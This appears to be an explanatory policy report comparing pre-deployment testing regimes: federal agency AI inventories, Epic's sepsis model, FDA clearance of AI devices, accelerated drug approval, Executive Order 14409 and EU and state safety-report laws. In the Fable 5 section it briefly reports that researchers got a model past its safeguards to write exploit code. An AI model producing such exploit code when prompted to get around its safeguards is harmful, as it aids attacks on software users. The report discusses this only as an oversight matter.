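| Veterans Affairs | Completed the answers for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Said it had paused or stopped every use that fell short |
| NASA | Had not finished an independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from one use; had not met all requirements for another |
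| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice | Had posted no update |

The deadline led the VA to stop using four tools, at least temporarily. But agencies had three ways to keep using a tool without finishing the required tests.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must tell the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and publish a summary. FedScoop found very few waivers. The Department of Energy had waived an independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact.

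Agencies may have had little need for waivers because they could decide that a tool was not high-impact. They did this for 110 uses of kinds that OMB presumes to be high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many said this was because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge because AI often informs a person who then decides. Friedler would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

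Some of the new labels are easy to defend. The two uses at the Department of Energy were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that seldom determines anyone's rights. Brookings found 32 uses that had lost their high-risk status since 2024, including tools that help FBI field offices sort threats. Relabelling the FBI tools is harder to defend because they can influence which threats an agent looks at first, even if the agent makes the final decision about each one.

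An agency can also classify a tool as a pilot, which exempts it from the requirements if it is limited in scale and duration and meets some other conditions. The exemption is sensible because a small trial is often the best way to test a tool. But FedScoop reported that when DHS eventually updated its inventory, ICE had moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to pilot status without explaining why. ICE had also deleted the tool's answers on safeguards, all of which had previously read "in-progress".

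The FBI had not completed any of the requirements for its nine deployed high-impact AI uses when it disclosed them in January 2026. By August, the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, had still not published an update, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, said a review board handles testing for every use in a variety of environments. The FBI may therefore have unpublished results, but outsiders can't tell whether it had them before deploying the tools. Noyes also said the FBI had approved 139 AI uses, compared with the 50 in its January inventory. The FBI plans to include the additional approvals in its next annual inventory.

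## Medical AI approved or bought before it is tested in hospitals

American hospitals often start using AI before anyone independent has tested it on patients like theirs. They can buy some tools without any regulator's approval. Others need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the usual form of clearance doesn't require a trial on patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. The model came with the records software, without FDA clearance, and hundreds of US hospitals switched it on.

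In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

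*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites a sepsis-alert model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. In 1,000 hospital stays with about 70 cases of sepsis, the model would raise alerts for 180 patients. Only about 23 of them, or one in eight, would have sepsis, and the model would miss the other 47 cases.

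Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, that was too imprecise to help doctors or patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can look accurate by flagging patients the doctor has noticed.

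*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's model have produced figures from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not rely on Epic's figure or Michigan's, and had to test the model on its own patients.

Hospitals that turned the model on before June 2021 did so before the Michigan finding was available. The patient data came from 2018 and 2019, so a hospital that had promptly run the same analysis on its own records could have had an answer about 18 months sooner.

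### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. The new version can be retrained on each hospital's past patients, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) was the first outside test across several health systems. It came out in February 2026, 39 months after the release, and compared the old and new versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems.

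| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2018 | November 2022 |
| Area under the curve, from Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Area under the curve at the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The last row assumes that each health system sets its alerts to catch 60% of cases.

This time Epic's figures proved accurate, and the hospitals that switched early had chosen well. They still get many false alarms. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within the next 12 hours.

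The score at which the model caught 60% of cases also differed widely between health systems. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss far more than 40% of its cases, while one that copied Michigan's could overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

Wong and colleagues collected all their data after the new version had gone live. They write that it would have been ideal to test both versions silently, with the software calculating scores but showing them to nobody. They could not do this because the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. But the hospitals ran the old version silently once the new one was live, so they could presumably have tested the new version silently first, while the old one sent the alerts.

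Such a test need not take long. Emory's part of the study used two months of data, which included 1,880 cases of sepsis. Waiting for the test would have meant two more months of alerts from the old version, which was worse. The test would have shown how accurate the model was but not whether it saved lives, which this study did not measure either.

More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have found that it works well on their own patients, but the study's late arrival no longer explains why the rest still use it.

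### How the FDA clears an AI device

Software that counts as a medical device generally reaches the market in four steps:

1. The maker looks for a "predicate", a similar device that is already legally on sale.
2. If there is one, the maker files a 510(k) submission, named after a section of the law. It argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate and usually includes technical tests, such as running the software on stored scans.
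3. The FDA reviews the submission and clears the device if it agrees.
4. The maker can then sell the device, and later makers can use it as their own predicate.

If a new kind of device has no predicate, the maker can use the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Most AI devices go through 510(k).

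The fourth step can lead to a chain of devices that each resemble the one before, none of them tested in a trial on patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial, and three to a trial that measured results such as deaths, serious illness or readmissions. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials.

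The count of trials is probably too low, because the team found them mainly through links on the FDA's summary pages. It also leaves out simpler tests. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices, or 56%. Such a study might show that software finds the same tumours as a radiologist. This kind of evidence may be enough for a tool that measures a heart chamber, but it is weaker for one that decides which patient a doctor sees first.

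### Recalls soon after clearance

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of these recalls, 79 (43%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. A recall doesn't always take a device off the market, since the maker may only have to correct the software.

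Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

Ren and colleagues studied a similar set of devices and found a weaker link between the lack of a clinical study and recalls. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The raw figures were similar to Lee's, with recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After the team adjusted for other differences, a typical device's estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges were wide and largely overlapped.

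Hardware may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment, but for 2.1% of standalone software. A company may recall a scanner for an electrical fault unrelated to its AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. The recall data don't establish that untested devices fail more often, though this is plausible.

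Recalls also cover only the faults that somebody noticed. Software that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases still runs normally, and people discover the problem only when they compare its scores with what happened to the patients.

### Approving updates in advance

A clearance covers the version the FDA reviewed, and a maker that changes the device significantly usually has to apply again. This rule suits AI models less well than devices like hip implants, because a developer may want to retrain a model every few months. Congress therefore allowed predetermined change control plans in 2022. The maker submits a plan with the device that describes the future changes, how each will be tested, what result each must achieve, and an assessment of the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application to release updates that stay within the plan and pass its tests.

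The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices at the end of 2024. The guidance is non-binding, as TechTarget notes.

A change plan sets a pass mark that an update must meet before release. The maker has to commit to the mark before it knows the result, which makes it harder to argue afterwards that a poor score is good enough. This could help with Epic's second model, which each hospital retrains. A plan could require the retrained model to reach a minimum accuracy on local patients left out of the training data before any alerts go live.

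The weakness is that the maker runs the tests and judges whether the update passed. The FDA approves the method in advance but doesn't have to see the results before patients are exposed to the new version. A plan also can't include tests for changes that nobody foresaw.

### Drugs that reach patients before the main trial

The FDA has much longer experience with approving drugs before confirming that they help patients. Since 1992, its accelerated approval program has let it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, this is often tumour shrinkage. The company then usually has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or better.

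Many of these trials finish late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 review by the health department's inspector general, found that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original deadline. Four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. The public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

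Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) found an even higher rate in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*. Of 100 trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021, 54 were late. This rate is higher partly because it includes trials that finished after the deadline.

*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives a more favourable count. Of 30 approvals that had waited more than 3.2 years for confirmation, it classes 22 as on time. Ten of those were meeting their original schedule, and the other twelve were on time only because the schedule had changed.

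A trial can also take many years and still meet its deadline. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* reports that the FDA gave the maker of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab nine years to finish its trial. In 2023, China's regulator proposed a four-year limit for all such trials, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*.

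### Starting the trial before approval

Some drug companies had not enrolled any patients in their confirmatory trials more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. In December 2022 Congress responded by letting the FDA require that the trial be "underway prior to approval". The law, now in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, also requires the FDA to set the trial's conditions by the day it approves the drug.

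The FDA explained what it means by "underway" in a draft, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). According to Targeted Oncology's summary (2025), the trial must have a target completion date, signs of progress and its first enrolled patients. The law lets the FDA decide whether to require such a trial, and the agency says it generally intends to, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025). Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, went further and said he would refuse accelerated approval without one, even for a drug that looked safe and effective (Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*).

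Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to shorten the wait for full approval. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won full approval. Approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Some of the difference is simply the head start those trials had. Companies with especially promising drugs may also start their trials sooner, so the law might shorten the wait less for other drugs.

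It is easier to enroll patients in a trial before a drug goes on sale. Afterward, they can get the drug from their doctor and have less reason to join a trial that may assign them to another treatment.

The new rule wouldn't have applied to Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, because the drug came through the ordinary approval route. In 2021, FDA experts argued that approving it would be a mistake, partly because the company had provided limited safety data. The FDA approved it anyway and ordered a 300-patient study of its safety, including the risk of liver damage. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that only 21 patients had enrolled by autumn 2025. At the average rate since approval, full enrolment would take more than 50 years. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably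 caused. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the approval.

### The case for approving early

The main argument for accelerated approval is that a trial ending in four years cannot help a patient who has no good treatment and may die within a year. The law requires the FDA to consider how severe the disease is and whether alternatives exist.

Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 Medicare patients received cancer drugs for 90 uses that had accelerated approval. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that early access gave them about 76,000 additional years of life, with three of the 90 approvals accounting for 68% of the gain. About 45% of the patients received a drug that extends survival in its approved use, while 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, or about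 $263,000 for each year of life gained.

The FDA could not have known in advance which three approvals would matter most. If it had waited for proof in every case, patients would have lost most of those years of life. But the confirmatory trials still matter, because most patients received drugs with no survival benefit.

The argument for early use is weaker for most medical AI. While a hospital waits for its radiology software to be tested, a radiologist still reads the scans. The wait can also be much shorter, because a hospital can often measure accuracy in a few months of silent testing. Early use is easier to justify where no specialist is available, such as in a rural clinic with nobody to read scans at night, though the clinic also has nobody to catch the software's mistakes.

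### Why withdrawal is slow

Early approval works better if the FDA can quickly withdraw drugs that fail. The 2022 law gave the agency a faster procedure, but the FDA still has to notify the company, explain its reasons, offer a meeting and allow a written appeal. It also has to invite public comments and publish its response to them. The company can ask for a hearing before an advisory committee if none has yet considered the withdrawal.

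Withdrawing a drug's approval can be much quicker when the company agrees to it. In June 2020 the FDA gave Zepzelca accelerated approval for previously treated small cell lung cancer. On 12 June 2026 its maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced the results of a trial with 724 patients. Those who took Zepzelca alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy. Jazz said in August that it planned to ask the FDA to remove this use from the label, and the approval ended on 30 September (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). That was 110 days after Jazz announced the results, but patients had been taking the drug for six years by then.

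Withdrawing a drug takes much longer when its maker and the regulator disagree. The confirmatory trial of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, ended in 2019, 64 months late, and did not confirm a benefit. Three years later the FDA was still preparing for a committee meeting on whether to withdraw the drug, BioPharma Dive reported. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* lists eight non-cancer drug uses whose confirmatory trials failed. The FDA had withdrawn only one, more than 11 years after approving it. Three others had gained full approval because other trials succeeded, so one failed trial isn't always conclusive.

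Lee and colleagues suggest instead that clearances for AI devices should lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. The FDA would no longer have to build a case for withdrawal, and a maker that delayed its study would lose sales instead of gaining time. But hospitals come to depend on these tools, as they did on Epic's alerts, so patients could be worse off if a sound device lost its clearance because a study ran three months late. The FDA would be under pressure to extend the deadline, as it has done for drugs. Testing the device silently before the hospital starts using it would avoid some of that pressure, because no doctor or nurse would depend on the device yet.

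## Government testing before release under US Executive Order 14409

Unlike many medical devices, general-purpose AI models don't need clearance from a US agency before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a formal way for the government to test the most capable models before their release. The testing is voluntary and covers only the danger of hacking.

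### What the order provides

The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The testing process has five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines when a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
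3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

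The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though press reports often describe them as the period before public release. If the government gets the model the full 30 days ahead and the partners then have it for two weeks before release, the public gets it 44 days after the government did. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gives the government its model only two days before the partners get it still complies with the order.

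Executive Order 14409 would not cover a model that can help make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could still test such a model under its separate agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards security.

### From 90 days to 30

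Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to the lobbying firm BGR, and some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the 90-day testing mandatory, but BGR, which compared the two versions, describes it as voluntary, which is probably right.

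Opponents had two main reasons. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argued in May that CAISI was already testing models before release without a new rule. It also warned that later administrations would turn a well-intentioned checkpoint into a political tool.

The drafters don't seem to have explained publicly why they wanted 90 days. One likely reason is that agencies need time to fix their own systems as well as test the model. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review may be too short to identify the risks.

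Thirty days contain 20 to 22 working days, about the same as the 20 in the EU's code of practice. Fourteen days contain only ten, and 90 contain about 64. With a longer window, testers would also have more models to test at once. If six developers each submitted a model every two months, the government would be testing three models at a time on average with 30 days for each, and nine with 90 days.

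Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry, because the rest of the order hardly changed.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government intervened in two releases in June, before it had finished writing the framework that the order called for.

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Three days after the release, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for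 everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to point out software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

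The Amazon result probably came late, though it is unclear when the researchers got it. Weeks of testing had missed the flaw, and another month might have missed it too, because testers can't try every possible prompt. Anthropic has an interest in playing the flaw down, but it also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is right, the government took a model away from hundreds of millions of people over a minor flaw. It could do so only because the model ran on computers Anthropic controlled.

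Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. Instead it started with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported.

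The broad launch followed on 9 July, after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). The public waited 13 days longer than OpenAI had intended. The government doesn't appear to have published its test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the wait led to any improvement.

OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making such limits the default, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that they keep the best tools from people who defend computer networks, among others.

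A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), an official likewise said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But a person familiar with the plans told CNBC that companies would in future need explicit government approval for the partners who get early access.

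### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but it has not published the text. Under the order, the framework should set out how the government protects a developer's secrets during testing and how the two sides choose trusted partners. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror the tests already under way.

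Even the companies have little information about the framework. Officials showed it to them at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. In September, sources said it was still unclear how a developer should approach the government, who would review the models and which models were covered. One source described the definition of covered models as the government telling companies "you know what I mean" (from Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026)).

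Companies outside the meetings know even less. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the records and then sued for them. The White House science office released 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in the pages beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy expected to agree on a schedule for further releases. The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

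There is also no public list of the models that have gone through the process. The best evidence is a senior US official's remark in September that testing by the US first "has been our policy with every new frontier model".

| Model | Release in 2026 | Government testing before release | Change to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | US and UK | Offline from 12 June to 1 July |
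| GPT-5.6 | Preview 26 June, broad launch 9 July | US | Broad launch 13 days late |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | UK; US unclear | Slowed by OpenAI for its own extra tests |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | US requested first review | None known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | UK; US unclear | None known |

Only the releases in the last three rows came after the framework, and the government is not known to have delayed any of them. OpenAI itself slowed GPT-6 Astra because the model might be rated Critical, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

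### Britain's turn to test

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to AISI until US officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Kelly (2026) relays the story from Politico in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Both companies appear to have complied, though neither replied when Kelly asked for confirmation. They released the models on 22 September, apparently without testing by AISI. Anything AISI found later would have come too late to affect the decision to release them. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

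It is also unclear whether the US government had finished its own tests by then. Politico reported two days after the release that US officials wanted to review the models first. If their review was still going on, both governments' results came after the release.

The senior official's reason for going first was that "they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more practical reason: the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. A model that is good at hacking may find flaws in government networks, so it is safer if fewer people have it until those flaws are fixed. But AISI had already tested Fable 5 before its June release, so the US had recently either accepted some risk of this kind or not thought it serious.

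Testing in sequence also takes longer. If the US uses its full 30 days and AISI then needs a week, the developer must wait 37 days or release the model before AISI has finished. If both test at the same time, they can finish within the 30 days.

The US reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's November release, which supports the report.

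### Whether the order is a gate

On paper, an AI developer can release a covered model under the order without any test. By contrast, the Pentagon can't start full production of a major weapon until the test report reaches Congress.

The developer formally makes the release decision, and the order does not require it to wait if the government's tests are unfinished on day 30. Officials can ask for more time, but the developer can refuse. If the tests go badly, the order gives officials no power to stop the release and does not require them to write a report.

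In practice, a developer that refuses a request has to consider the export controls imposed on Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these controls were an implicit threat to every later model, and that the process is voluntary in name only. The Center usually opposes Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as a licensing regime in practice. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the controls took effect. It said this was the best route to a broad release, which could be true even if the threat also influenced its decision.

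The government's legal power to do this is uncertain. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory process unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorized it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether the export rules fit the Fable 5 order, partly because the administration had repealed the rule that would have covered model weights. But Anthropic had to obey at once, and a court case could have taken much longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

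The government has therefore shown that it can stop a release, but not that a bad test result will lead it to do so. In June the decision depended on what a few officials thought of a report from Amazon, not on a test agreed in advance. Their letter to Anthropic gave no specific reasons. Another official might ignore a much worse result. Because the results are secret, the public might never learn that the government had found a danger and let the release go ahead.

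### Who sets the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Experts outside the government have no way to catch a mistake. Under the order, the Treasury and CISA do help develop the measurements and the director has to consult other officials, but the director has the final say.

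The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It admits that an extra assessor takes time. If handing over each model took a week, the testers would lose almost a quarter of their 30 days, so it would be better for the centres to check the method in advance than to repeat every test.

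The White House has said little to defend the secrecy. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published questions and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. Neither reason applies to procedural rules, such as how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the outcome. Secrecy can also hinder compliance. The LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* includes the objection that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so many of the people building a model may be unable to learn whether it is covered.

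The argument for releasing models quickly is stronger. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks responded, "This is how you lose the AI race", and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. If an American model is delayed, attackers can use a Chinese one instead. Delaying a release still gives the government time to fix its own systems, but that time is worth less as rival models get closer to American ones.

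### Bills in Congress

Congress can make testing mandatory, which the order can't do. The Congressional Research Service mentions two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, though its title suggests it is mainly about discrimination. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, assessment and security testing of the most advanced models.

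The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the gaps. It wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, provided the government discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Anthropic took a similar position on the day it had to withdraw Fable 5, repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

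A bill would also have to specify what happens if the tests are unfinished on day 30. If the developer could go ahead anyway, it would have a reason to cooperate slowly. If it had to wait until the testers were done, a short-staffed agency could delay a harmless model for months. US merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger generally have to wait 30 days, and the government can extend the wait by formally asking for more information. After that, it has to go to court to block the deal.

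## Laws that set a date for the safety report

The federal testing process is voluntary, but the European Union and three American states have laws that tie a safety report to a model's release. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to the most powerful models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it for those models since 2 August 2026.

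Such a law can impose up to three duties on a company: to publish a report by a certain day, whatever it contains; to have test results by that day; and to hold back the model until the results are good enough. A company that publishes alarming results on launch day meets the first two duties but not the third.

### The European rules

According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Act's safety rules cover companies that used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model they offer in the EU, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. The Act requires these companies to evaluate their models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that they should evaluate a model before first putting it on the market.

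Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) give the detailed dates in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies can sign the code as a way of complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter. Meta has not, so it has to use other adequate means to show that it complies.

For a company that has signed, a release goes through five steps:

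1. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it.
2. It approves its safety framework within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release.
3. It carries out a full risk assessment before release. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
4. It gives the AI Office a model report by the day of release, with nothing blacked out unless national security law requires it.
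5. It updates the report if something later undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the Act's first deadline. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they often know long before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before anyone has a meaningful test result.

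The code lets a company deliver the model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. The detailed test results can follow three weeks after release, but the assessment itself must be complete by release.

The model report must also describe whether and how outside testers' input informed the decision to release. The public may not see this, because companies only have to publish a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

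### The American state laws

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when or before they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Smaller developers have to report little more than the release date, the intended uses, the kinds of output and a way to contact the company. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

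Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. The law also requires confidential summaries about internal use, regardless of the release date.

Kodama and Chen describe New York's RAISE Act as quite similar to California's law, but with a more detailed framework and a deadline of 72 hours, rather than 15 days, for reporting serious incidents.

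Illinois goes further than California and New York by making an outside check compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes this as an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting in 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that California and New York both considered compulsory outside evaluation but dropped it from their final texts. California now asks developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

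An auditor who comes once a year can find that the company skipped a test it had promised, but probably months after the release.

| What must exist | Law | Latest day, counting release as day 0 | Who must get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a very large model | EU AI Act | 14 days after the company knows; often months before release | European Commission |
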